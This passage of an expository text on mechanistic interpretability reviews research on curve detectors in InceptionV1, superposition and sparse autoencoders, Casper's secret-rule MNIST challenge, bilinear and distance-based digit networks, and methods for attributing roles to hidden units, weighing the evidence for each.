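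*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the team's most thorough study, tested ten units in an early layer called mixed3b in several ways. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation. Curves made a good test case because a computer can draw them in any size and orientation, and the units are only a few layers from the pixels.

Searches for the images that most activate each of the units studied always produced curves, even when the searches were designed to produce varied images. This makes it unlikely that any of these units responds about equally to two unrelated things, which a single picture could have hidden.

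Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand for one unit, 3b:379, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. He grouped them into curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, and images with no curve. The unit's strong activations came mainly from curves in its preferred orientation, and curves in the wrong orientation pushed its total furthest below zero.

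The weak activations were harder to explain. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve according to Cammarata's labels. The team therefore multiplied the size of each level of activation by its frequency, as a rough measure of its effect on later layers. An activation of 500 in one of every 1,000 cases then counts as much as an activation of 50 in one of every 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

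The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. When they drew the earlier features that had activated the unit, faint curves appeared in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had trouble telling faint ones from afterimages, and the team suggested that the unit detected curves better than a person does. The drawings are weak support for this because they depict the network's own earlier features, which include small curves, so they could show a curve where a person would not find one in the photograph.

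Artificial curves avoid the labelling problem, since whoever draws one knows what it contains. The best drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Angles activated the units less, but the response grew as the team rounded an angle into an arc. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. When the team rotated an image that activated one unit, that unit's activation faded and the next unit in the family became active.

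The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius shifted a unit's activation by several standard deviations, so the units are fragile in much the same way as digit networks. There were gaps between the units' preferred orientations, two of them large, where no curve detector responded strongly. Other units, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

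All of these tests concern what activates a unit. Lehky and Sejnowski had found that knowing this isn't enough to tell what the network uses the unit for, so the team also examined the weights into and out of the curve detectors.

### How the network builds a curve

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. According to a summary by Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, in his Alignment Newsletter, early units detect edges at different angles, later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and the curve detectors combine those. At each stage, a unit has positive weights from earlier units whose line or curve follows the outline of the shape it detects.

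A simplified arch detector shows why this works. Suppose earlier units detect rising, flat and falling lines on the left, in the middle and on the right. The arch detector gives a weight of +1 to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It gives −1 to a falling line on the left and to a rising line on the right, and 0 to everything else. Its bias is −1, and its output passes through a ReLU.

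| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising, +1 | flat, +1 | falling, +1 | 3 | 2 |
| Flat line | flat, 0 | flat, +1 | flat, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising line | rising, +1 | rising, 0 | rising, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | falling, −1 | flat, +1 | rising, −1 | −1 | 0 |

The real weights have the same pattern. Between each small-curve unit and each curve detector there is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the grid contains a curve of positive weights with small negative weights or zeros around it. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. (To get these grids, Olah and colleagues multiplied together two successive sets of weights and ignored a ReLU between them, so the grids are slightly simplified.)

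The grids also rotate. Let $W_{\theta,\varphi}(r)$ be the weight from a small-curve unit with orientation $\varphi$, at position $r$ relative to the centre, to a curve detector with orientation $\theta$. If $R_\alpha$ means a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, then approximately

$$W_{\theta+\alpha,\;\varphi+\alpha}(R_\alpha r) \approx W_{\theta,\varphi}(r)$$

Turning both units by the same angle turns the grid between them by that angle too. For instance, turning the arch detector a quarter turn clockwise gives a detector for the right-hand side of a circle, which responds to a falling line at the top, a vertical one in the middle and a rising one at the bottom. Training produced this symmetry without anyone building it in. Because of it, someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine. Shah estimates that such symmetries reduce the amount to explain by a factor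 of about 50.

The curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces in the next layer, so their outgoing weights also fit the label. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the incoming weights that anything unrelated to curves activates the detectors, but they found many small weights whose purpose they did not know.

The team also traced circuits for more complicated objects. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one path for dogs' heads facing left and a mirror-image path for heads facing right. Each path inhibits the other, and later units respond to a head facing either way. If this account is right, damage to one path should affect only the classification of animals facing that way. The pictures of units had mostly lacked this kind of intervention test, but Olah reports that when the team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified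 animals facing right.

### Curve detectors with handwritten weights

The handmade curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* are a stricter test. The team made them with a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in the curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and according to Shah, the person who set them didn't look at the original network while doing so.

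The handmade units roughly matched the learned ones on drawn curves but did less well with varied colours and textures. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance when the team replaced its learned curve detectors with the handmade ones.

This is good evidence that the team understood the main algorithm, because the later layers had been trained with the original curve detectors and could still use replacements built from a description. But overall performance is a lenient test of ten units in a network of about 10,000, since it may not drop much even if those ten stop working. The trouble with colours and textures also suggests that some of the small weights left out of the description were useful.

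### Units with several meanings

Many units in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Pictures of the unit show whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets separately, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

Units with several meanings are a serious obstacle to reading weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of them matter.

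Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such units arise. In one layer, a unit detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such car unit and instead spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which suggests that the mixing brings some advantage. Olah and colleagues called this mixing "superposition" and proposed that it lets a layer store more features than it has units.

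A layer of two units can store three features, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad d_{\text{clock}} = (-1,\ 0)$$

The first number in each pair is the activation of unit 1 when that feature is present, and the second is that of unit 2. Unit 1 has an activation of 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car, so someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. But a unit in the next layer can still look for cats by using $d_{\text{cat}}$ as its weights. If the picture contains only a cat, only a car or only a clock, its total is

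$$\text{cat: } 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, \qquad \text{car: } 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5, \qquad \text{clock: } -0.5 + 0 = -0.5$$

Each feature adds −0.5 to the readings for the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. When only one feature is present, a ReLU sets the negative readings to 0 and the result is exactly right. When a cat and a car are both present, their readings fall to 0.5. When all three features are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0.

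How much this costs depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present in a fraction $p$ of images, independently of the others, then two or more are present in a fraction

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.05$, this is about 0.7% of images. If the layer instead gave one unit to cats and the other to cars and ignored clocks, it would be wrong about clocks in 5% of images. Storing all three features causes errors in fewer images whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

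Interference can be much weaker in a larger layer. A layer of 256 units can hold only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in such a layer typically shift each other's readings by only about 0.06, up or down, instead of lowering them by 0.5.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to pass a list of features through a smaller hidden layer and rebuild the list. The networks kept only the most important features when features were usually present, but when features were rarely present, they stored more features than they had hidden units, sometimes at evenly spaced angles. As in the example with cats and cars, the hidden activations in these networks could be negative. In InceptionV1, a ReLU prevents negative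 activations, so the arithmetic is less simple.

### Recovering features from mixed units

If features are directions, a researcher has to find the directions before reading the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that looks for them. It works on the same principle as the autoencoders that found pen strokes in MNIST digits, but its input is the activations of a layer in the network under study, and it usually has more features than that layer has units. It rewrites the layer's activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i(x)$ that are never negative:

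$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In a standard version, with directions of length 1, training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths to minimize

$$\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The right-hand term penalizes large total strength, which favours descriptions that use few features.

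The three directions for cats, cars and clocks show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so for any positive number $c$, strengths of $1+c$ for the cat, $c$ for the car and $c$ for the clock give the same activations as a cat alone, and therefore the same rebuilding error. The penalty is $\lambda(1+3c)$ for the mixture but only $\lambda$ for the cat alone, so training favours the description that contains only a cat.

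Researchers first showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. Gorton (2024) applied them to five early layers of the image network InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She trained them on a total of 5 billion samples of activations from ImageNet photographs, sampling more from positions with strong activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce weak ones. The autoencoder for the curve detectors had eight times as many features as its part of the layer had units.

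Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves as the 2020 study. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations for which the earlier study had found no unit. The network represented those curves as mixtures of units, so a study that examined one unit at a time could not find them.

She also examined one of the units that respond to curves in two orientations. It contributed mainly to three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the two-orientation feature fell, and those of the two single-orientation features rose. This supports her suspicion, because the penalty is smaller when a curve is described with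 one feature that points in the right direction than with two that each point partly away from it. It also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

In another case, a unit for boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton looked at random examples from ten levels of activation, so as not to judge a feature only by the images that activate it most. But she tested only what activates the new features, not whether later layers use them. She presented her cases as examples and did not claim to show how common they are.

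She may also have missed some features. For the layer with the curve detectors, she had trained the autoencoder on only one of several parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. When she later trained one on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated on that branch had only around 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this limitation matters less for them than for others.

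### Disputes over the evidence

Curves are an easy case because researchers already knew of similar detectors in the visual cortex of animals. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether the team found what it expected and ignored the rest. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly answers this objection by describing a family of units that nobody had predicted. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

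Olah also reported that, of around 10,000 units in InceptionV1, the team understood about 3,000 "quite well", including around 80% of those in the early layers. The rate in the later layers must therefore have been below 30%. The count relies on the team's own judgement, and even in the early layers some labels are a matter of opinion. One unit just after the curve detectors detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, but without looking at the photographs, it seems to respond to upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at other angles.

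There is less evidence that the same circuits occur in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known image networks, and in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made the stronger claim that different networks learn the same weights between the same features. But he says in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn meaningful features.

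Human labour is another problem. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Even at a week for every ten units, one person would need about 19 years to study 10,000. Cammarata and colleagues replied that most of those months went into detail and new methods, and that a few seconds with a unit's pictures and strongest examples usually reveal its main function. This reply is fair for units with one meaning but less convincing for polysemantic units, because the pictures show that a unit has several meanings without showing which connections belong to each.

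Other researchers have tried to automate the work. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses an idea similar to Optimal Brain Damage, but it estimates how much each kernel matters to one chosen feature instead of to the total error. Deleting the kernels that matter least leaves a smaller circuit that still computes the feature, and a program can draw a diagram of that circuit. A person still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

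Researchers also disagree about what would prove an explanation correct. Some want standard benchmarks, and others want studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues proposed testing claims about circuits as natural scientists test theirs, with experiments that could refute them, such as editing a circuit's weights. They admitted that this standard applies most easily to very small parts of a network. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field's methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements.

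Automatic methods haven't settled the matter, because they need a numerical score for how well a circuit reproduces the original. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes circuits for whole categories of object. Typically, 5% of the connections were enough to reach 85% of the full network's score, but with about 13% of the connections, the typical peak score was 188% of the full network's. The paper suggests that the full network has to use inhibition to balance competing paths, which the small circuits lack. If so, a circuit can get a high score by leaving out part of what the network does. Andrade (2025) set a tighter limit on how far the score could fall and got circuits that averaged 90.9% of the full network's score on new images, but these kept roughly half of the network.

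## Digit networks taken apart, 2023–2026

The team that explained curve detectors had chosen an easy case. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained that too much of the field relied on hand-picked networks and tasks. He had therefore chosen the problem for other researchers in February 2023, when he trained a digit network on a secret rule and challenged anyone to recover the rule from the network.

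### A network with secret labels

Casper's rule divided the MNIST images into two groups of roughly equal size, which he labelled 0 and 1. He trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and it labelled 95.58% of the test images correctly. Entrants received the network and could use the images, but not the labels. Casper hinted that a single sentence could state the rule and that a particular picture of a 1 might help. To win, an entrant had to find the rule and show how the network applied it.

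Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle in about 24 hours of work. They started at the end of the network, where a layer of 200 units feeds two outputs, one for each label. Only the difference between the two outputs affects the answer, so they subtracted one output's 200 weights from the other's. This gave one number per unit, a measure of how strongly that unit pushes the network towards label 1.

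They then recorded the 200 activations for many images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these varied most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. Plotted along these directions, the images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 near the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms. The network seemed to output 1 for two separate reasons.

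Feature visualization showed what the arms were. The pictures for whole directions were unclear, but most pictures for single units showed either a 1 or the same 1 in negative. The two kinds of units pointed along different arms. Casper's hint image was the farthest point on the first arm. The farthest image on the second arm was a 0, which didn't help, but when they swapped black and white in the hint image, the result lined up with the second arm.

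By trial and error, they found a score that separated the labels. If $x_i$ is a pixel of the image and $c_i$ the same pixel of the hint, both between 0 and 1, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Ink on top of the 1 raises the score, and ink anywhere else lowers it. The rule labels an image 0 if its score falls between two thresholds, and 1 otherwise. It agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The thresholds were set on the same images, but two numbers can't fit 60,000 labels very closely by accident, so agreement would probably be similar on new images.

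Casper's own rule used a distance. It adds up the differences between the image and the hint, pixel by pixel, ignoring their signs, and gives the label 1 if the total is small or large and 0 if it is in between. This looks unlike the rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but the two are almost the same. If every pixel of the hint is fully black or fully white, then

$$\sum_i \lvert x_i - c_i\rvert = \sum_i c_i - 2\,s(x)$$

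so a middling score always means a middling distance. For a hint of three pixels, (0, 1, 0), the image (0, 1, 0) has a distance of 0 and a score of 0.5. A blank image has a distance of 1 and a score of 0, and the image (1, 0, 1) has a distance of 3 and a score of −1. Digits in MNIST have some grey pixels at the edges of their strokes, so for the real hint the match is close but not exact.

The V-shaped plot and the score suggested an explanation but did not prove it, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested it by changing the network. They claimed that 48 of the 200 units detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. They first set the detectors' activations to zero, but this test failed. The negative-1 detectors have activations below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero partly switched them on, and the network labelled almost every image 1. They then set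 each unit to the lowest activation it had on any image. With the 1 detectors off, the network did no better than chance on images that resembled the 1, but almost as well as before on images that resembled the negative. Switching off the negative-1 detectors had the opposite effect.

Their last test, causal scrubbing, replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different image, wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If a 1 detector should be off for an image, its activation can come from any other image for which it should be off. If it should be on, its activation comes from an image with nearly the same score. Activations for the 121 idle units can come from any image. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made all these swaps at once, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same, so the other 6–7% must depend on something the explanation leaves out.

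Casper confirmed the rule and called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He also regretted giving the hint image, because one person had used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside it. Several other people got stuck.

The result is strong because the explanation predicts the network's answers, correctly predicts the effect of switching units off, and yields a short formula that can replace the network on about 24 out of 25 images. Casper also had not designed the network to be readable. But the network's task was to compare every image with one template, and the entrants knew in advance that a one-sentence rule existed. There is no guarantee that such a rule exists for a network that tells ten digits apart.

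In the companion challenge, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of how a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, labelled pairs of numbers. They argued that it had largely memorized the pattern of labels and never learned the intended rule. Casper accepted this as a qualified solution and took it as evidence that some networks interpolate between examples and so may contain no neat program to recover.

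### Multiplying instead of thresholding

In an ordinary network, the effect of a weight depends on which units the sigmoid or ReLU has switched on, and that changes from image to image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed the difficulty by removing the function. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.) Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

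$$h_a = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$$

Multiplication is nonlinear, so the layers don't collapse into one weighted sum. But the result contains only products of pairs of inputs, and these are easy to collect. If the output for digit $k$ gives hidden unit $a$ the weight $p_{ka}$, then

$$y_k = \sum_a p_{ka}\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T} B_k\, x, \qquad B_k = \sum_a p_{ka}\, w_a v_a^{\mathsf T}$$

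The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $B_k$ is the effect on the output of having ink in pixels $i$ and $j$ together. An expression like $x^{\mathsf T}Bx$ is called a quadratic form.

For 784 pixels, each matrix has 614,656 entries, which is no improvement on a list of weights. Linear algebra offers a way to shorten it. Since $x_ix_j$ equals $x_jx_i$, anyone can replace the entries for $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ with their average without changing the output. A matrix that is symmetric in this way has a set of eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches or flips but does not turn. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching, and it is negative if the direction flips. With eigenvectors $u_m$ of length 1 and eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, the output becomes

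$$y_k = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(u_m \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector works like a template. The network compares the image with every template, squares each match, multiplies it by its eigenvalue and adds up the results. The templates don't interact, so a person can look at them one at a time.

Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Take a hidden unit that computes

$$(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

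Its two sets of weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and pictures of them suggest a unit concerned with the sum of the pixels and the difference between them. The matrix and its symmetric version are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The unit counts ink in the first pixel as evidence for something and ink in the second as evidence against it. For an image of (0.9, 0.2), the product is 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and the eigenvectors give the same result, 0.81 − 0.04.

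A unit that computed $(2x_1 + 2x_2)(\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2)$ would have different weights but the same matrix, and so the same eigenvectors. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the matrix either. Eigenvectors therefore avoid much of the ambiguity in comparing weights from separate training runs, such as Burrell's. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same bilinear network several times, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

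### Strokes found in the weights

In the MNIST network of Pearce and colleagues, the pixels feed into a linear layer, then a bilinear layer, then ten outputs. The larger version they illustrate has 512 eigenvalues for each digit, but only a few are far from zero. They drew the corresponding eigenvectors as images without running the network on any digits.

For most digits, the leading positive eigenvector shows a curved segment typical of that digit, or something like the whole digit. The first two positive eigenvectors for 5 detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors show evidence against a digit. One for 5 responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 shows ink that would turn a 4 into a 9. Pearce and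 colleagues found the negative eigenvectors generally less intuitive.

Because of the squaring, ink in a bright region of one of these pictures can raise or lower the value, depending on where else the image has ink. For example, an eigenvector with a positive stroke at one height and a negative stroke just below it gives a large value if the image has a stroke at only one of those heights, and a small value if it has strokes at both.

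Deleting all but a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, or one test image in 10,000. A few dozen pictures, each with a positive or negative number attached, therefore summarize most of what this network does. The weights of an ordinary network have not allowed nearly as good a summary.

The pictures also help explain individual mistakes, which the group that built the 1989 digit readers had never traced through the parameters. In one case that Pearce and colleagues examined, the network read a 2 as a 7. It recognizes most 2s by the line at the bottom and the curve at the top, but this 2 had only traces of both. Its flat top and steep stroke better matched the leading eigenvector for 7. In another case, the network read a badly drawn 5 correctly, although the evidence for 5, 6 and 8 was about equal. The network chose 5 because the evidence against it was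 by far the weakest.

The eigenvectors were not this clear in every network. Without any regularization during training, they concentrated on a few stray pixels near the edge of the image. The best remedy was to add random noise to the training images, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose a unit with weights $w$ should output $y$, and each pixel receives independent noise $n_i$ with variance $s^2$. Its average squared error is

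$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+n) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + s^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

The last term makes every weight costly, so training keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than it costs. With noise in pixels that are otherwise always blank, training shrinks their weights towards zero instead of leaving them at their random starting values. (The calculation is for a plain weighted sum, but noise puts a similar cost on the weights of a bilinear unit.)

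When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels, the network's eigenvectors predictably came to include several copies of the same stroke in different places. They write in the main text that adding noise to the images also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but their measurements in an appendix show that noise increases the number, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it. So the noise setting that makes each eigenvector cleaner may not leave the fewest to examine.

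### Testing the pictures

Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to design images that should fool the network. Adding the eigenvector for a stroke of a 3 to an image might also activate eigenvectors for other digits, because they overlap. They therefore computed a mask that matches one chosen eigenvector and none of the other leading ones. Suppose there are only two, $u_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The mask $m = (1,\ -0.75)$ gives

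$$u_1 \cdot m = 1, \qquad u_2 \cdot m = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$$

The mask doesn't look much like $u_1$, since half of it is there to cancel the overlap. Similarly, a mask based on an eigenvector that clearly resembled a 3 looked nothing like a 3, yet it made the network misread digits as 3s far more often than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. For a network trained without noise, the researchers made a mask that changed only pixels near the edge, where fewer than 1% of images have ink, and it also fooled the network. They built these masks from the weights alone, without first testing candidates on the network, so the attacks are predictions about new inputs. The attacks are also an example of the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had described.

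Pearce and colleagues also studied Casper's secret rule by training a bilinear network on the same kind of labels. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the 1. The network squares the dot product of this eigenvector $u$ with the input image $x$. The result, $(u\cdot x)^2$, is large both for images that resemble the 1 and for images that resemble its negative, and a learned bias sets the threshold. Two further eigenvectors seemed to reflect quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularization. This method finds the rule far more quickly than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's did, and it needs neither the hint nor the MNIST images. But Pearce and colleagues knew the answer beforehand, and they acknowledge that their method does not work on Casper's original network.

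Casper's network and the bilinear network learned nearly the same labels, but Casper's used 79 working units in two groups, while the bilinear network used a single squared template.

By all three standards, the bilinear digit network is probably the best-explained network that classifies all ten digits. The eigenvectors predict its mistakes, masks made from them change its answers as expected, and a version rebuilt from a few of them is almost as accurate. But nobody has shown that a person could write those eigenvectors from a description of digits. The rebuilt network uses numbers learned in training, and a phrase like "detects the top stroke of a 5" doesn't specify most of them.

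This network was also designed to be readable, which may increase its error. Pearce and colleagues tested this on small language models. After the same number of passes through the training text, the bilinear model had an error of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model with a widely used alternative. With equal training time, the errors were nearly equal, at 1.337 and 1.336. The method is also harder to apply to deeper networks, because a middle layer has no outputs called "3" or "7" to start from. Researchers must first find meaningful directions some other way, such as with a sparse autoencoder.

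Ordinary digit networks may be closer to bilinear ones than their design suggests. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) gives formulas for the quadratic function that best approximates a network with one hidden layer. For networks trained on MNIST, quadratics explained well over 95% of the variance in the outputs. The formulas assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, which pixel values don't. An approximation that misses 5% of the variance has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22% of an output's standard deviation, which is enough to reverse the ranking of 4 and 9 when their scores are close. The eigenvectors of such an approximation would therefore describe the network's general behavior better than its behavior on ambiguous digits.

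### Two networks with the same score

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, made a cleaner comparison with two digit networks that have no hidden layer at all. In both, 784 pixels feed ten outputs directly. The first is the usual kind, in which output $i$ has the score $w_i \cdot x$. In the second, output $i$ measures how far the image is from its weights, and a shorter distance means a higher probability:

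$$d_i = \lVert w_i - x\rVert, \qquad p_i = \frac{1/d_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}$$

The constant $n$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. For example, with $n = 2$ and two outputs at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The usual network classified 92.50% of the test images correctly and the distance-based one 92.49%, a difference of one image. The distance-based network's weights form ten recognizable digits with almost exactly zero around the border, while the usual network's weights are hard to make out as digits. The border is clean because a blank pixel with weight $w$ adds $w^2$ to the squared distance, so training can bring an image closer to its own digit by moving that weight to zero. Training does not push the usual network's border weights toward zero in this way.

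Networks with equal accuracy can differ inside, and a test score can't show whether an explanation of a network is right. Even with equal scores, the two networks could give different answers on as many as 1,500 images.

On the other hand, the two methods are more closely related than the pictures suggest. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert w_i - x\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\left(w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)$$

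The first term on the right is the same for all ten digits, so the closest weights are always those with the largest value in the brackets. That value is an ordinary weighted sum plus a bias. An ordinary network could therefore have the same ten digit-shaped sets of weights and make the same choice for every image as a network that picks the closest weights. Its weights could also look much stranger, because adding any image, such as a photograph of a cat, to all ten sets changes all ten scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Part of what people see in pictures of these weights is an accident of training that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

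Readable weights can also leave much about a network unexplained. The network of Baek and colleagues picks the digit whose weights are closest to the image. Its weights look like typical digits, but they must differ from the average 0, the average 1 and so on in ways that greatly affect accuracy. Comparing each image with those averages reached only 82.0% in the test by Goworek and colleagues, so the network is right on at least 1,049 images that the averages get wrong. A person looking at the weights may not notice how they differ from the averages.

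### Ordinary networks, unit by unit

Other researchers have tried to explain what each unit in an ordinary digit network contributes. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, used a theory from philosophy in which a reason can support several propositions, each with a different strength. This suits units that respond to more than one digit. They applied the theory to a network they call LeNet, though it is larger than the 1989 original, with 32 and 64 feature maps and a hidden layer of 128 units. The network classified over 99% of the test digits correctly.

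They recorded each unit's activation $u(x)$ on 1,024 test images. If every image counts equally, the strength with which the unit supports "this is a 3" comes to

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{u(x)} \text{ over the 3s}}{\text{average of } e^{u(x)} \text{ over the other digits}}$$

A unit whose activation is 1 for every image of a 3 and 0 for everything else gets a strength of 0.5. A negative strength means the unit's activation is evidence against a 3. Units in the early layers had strengths close to zero for every digit, and units in later layers had strengths further from zero, which fits the idea that early units respond to shapes that many digits share.

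The exponential makes the measure sensitive to rare, strong responses. A unit with an activation of 6 on one in every hundred images of a 3, and 0 on all other images, would get a strength of 0.81. It would rank above the unit that responds to every 3, though it is useless for most 3s.

Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested the strengths by changing activations in the hidden layer. In the easier test, they took an image of a digit, found the 20 units that counted most strongly against it, and replaced each activation $a$ with $m - 3a$, where $m$ is the unit's average activation. If the average is 1 and the activation is −2, the new one is 7. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. In the harder test, they tried to make the network answer with a particular wrong digit by setting the 20 units that most supported that digit to $m - 5a$. This worked about 60% of the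 time for most digits, but less often for 3, 4 and 9.

The harder test is much better evidence, because large changes are less likely to produce one particular digit out of ten by accident. In the easier test, pushing 20 of 128 units far outside their normal range might well change the answer whichever units they were. A comparison with 20 random units would show how much of the perfect score depends on which units were chosen. Even in the harder test, a 60% success rate after such large changes suggests that the strengths are only a rough guide to what the units do together. The failures on 4 and 9 may arise because the two digits share most of their strokes, so the units supporting one tend to support the other.

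Training can make the strengths more reliable. When Hornischer and Leitgeb rewarded each output unit for being strong evidence for its own digit, the harder test succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time for every digit, and accuracy did not fall. The network also resisted adversarial changes better. When a standard attack shifted each pixel by 0.25, it classified 44.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 27.1% for a network without the extra training. Another version of the reward raised the success rate above 90% for all digits except 2, but did not make the network more resistant.

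The method assigns roles to units in an ordinary network and partly passes an intervention test. It does not describe the shapes the units respond to, and nobody could build a digit reader from the strengths. The roles also apply to only one network, since different hidden units supported the 3 after training from a different random start.

*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) looked for rules about activations, such as "if unit 19 in layer 1 is above 5.66, and so on, then the image is a 6". Averaged over the ten digits and some shared shapes such as circles, the rules were right in 99.63% of the cases they covered, but they covered only 60.30% of the images they should have. The rule for 7 missed nearly half of the 7s. The rules had an average of 23.4 conditions, too many to keep in mind, and each condition concerns a unit whose own role is unknown. For six of the ten digits,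 the first condition concerns the unit in layer 3 with the same number as the digit. This is apparently the output unit itself, in which case the first condition for identifying a 2, for example, is that the network's output for 2 is high.

Such rules become long partly because ordinary networks spread their evidence across many hidden units. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) examined which hidden units an MNIST network activates for each image. Images of the same digit tended to produce similar patterns, but the network did not rely on any single hidden unit. Removing the least important units can shorten the rules. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to do this with mathematical guarantees, and its test cases include an MNIST network with only 24 hidden units. A proof that a smaller circuit reproduces an answer would settle a question that experiments often leave open,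 but a person would still have to work out what the remaining units compute.

### Language models as readers of weights

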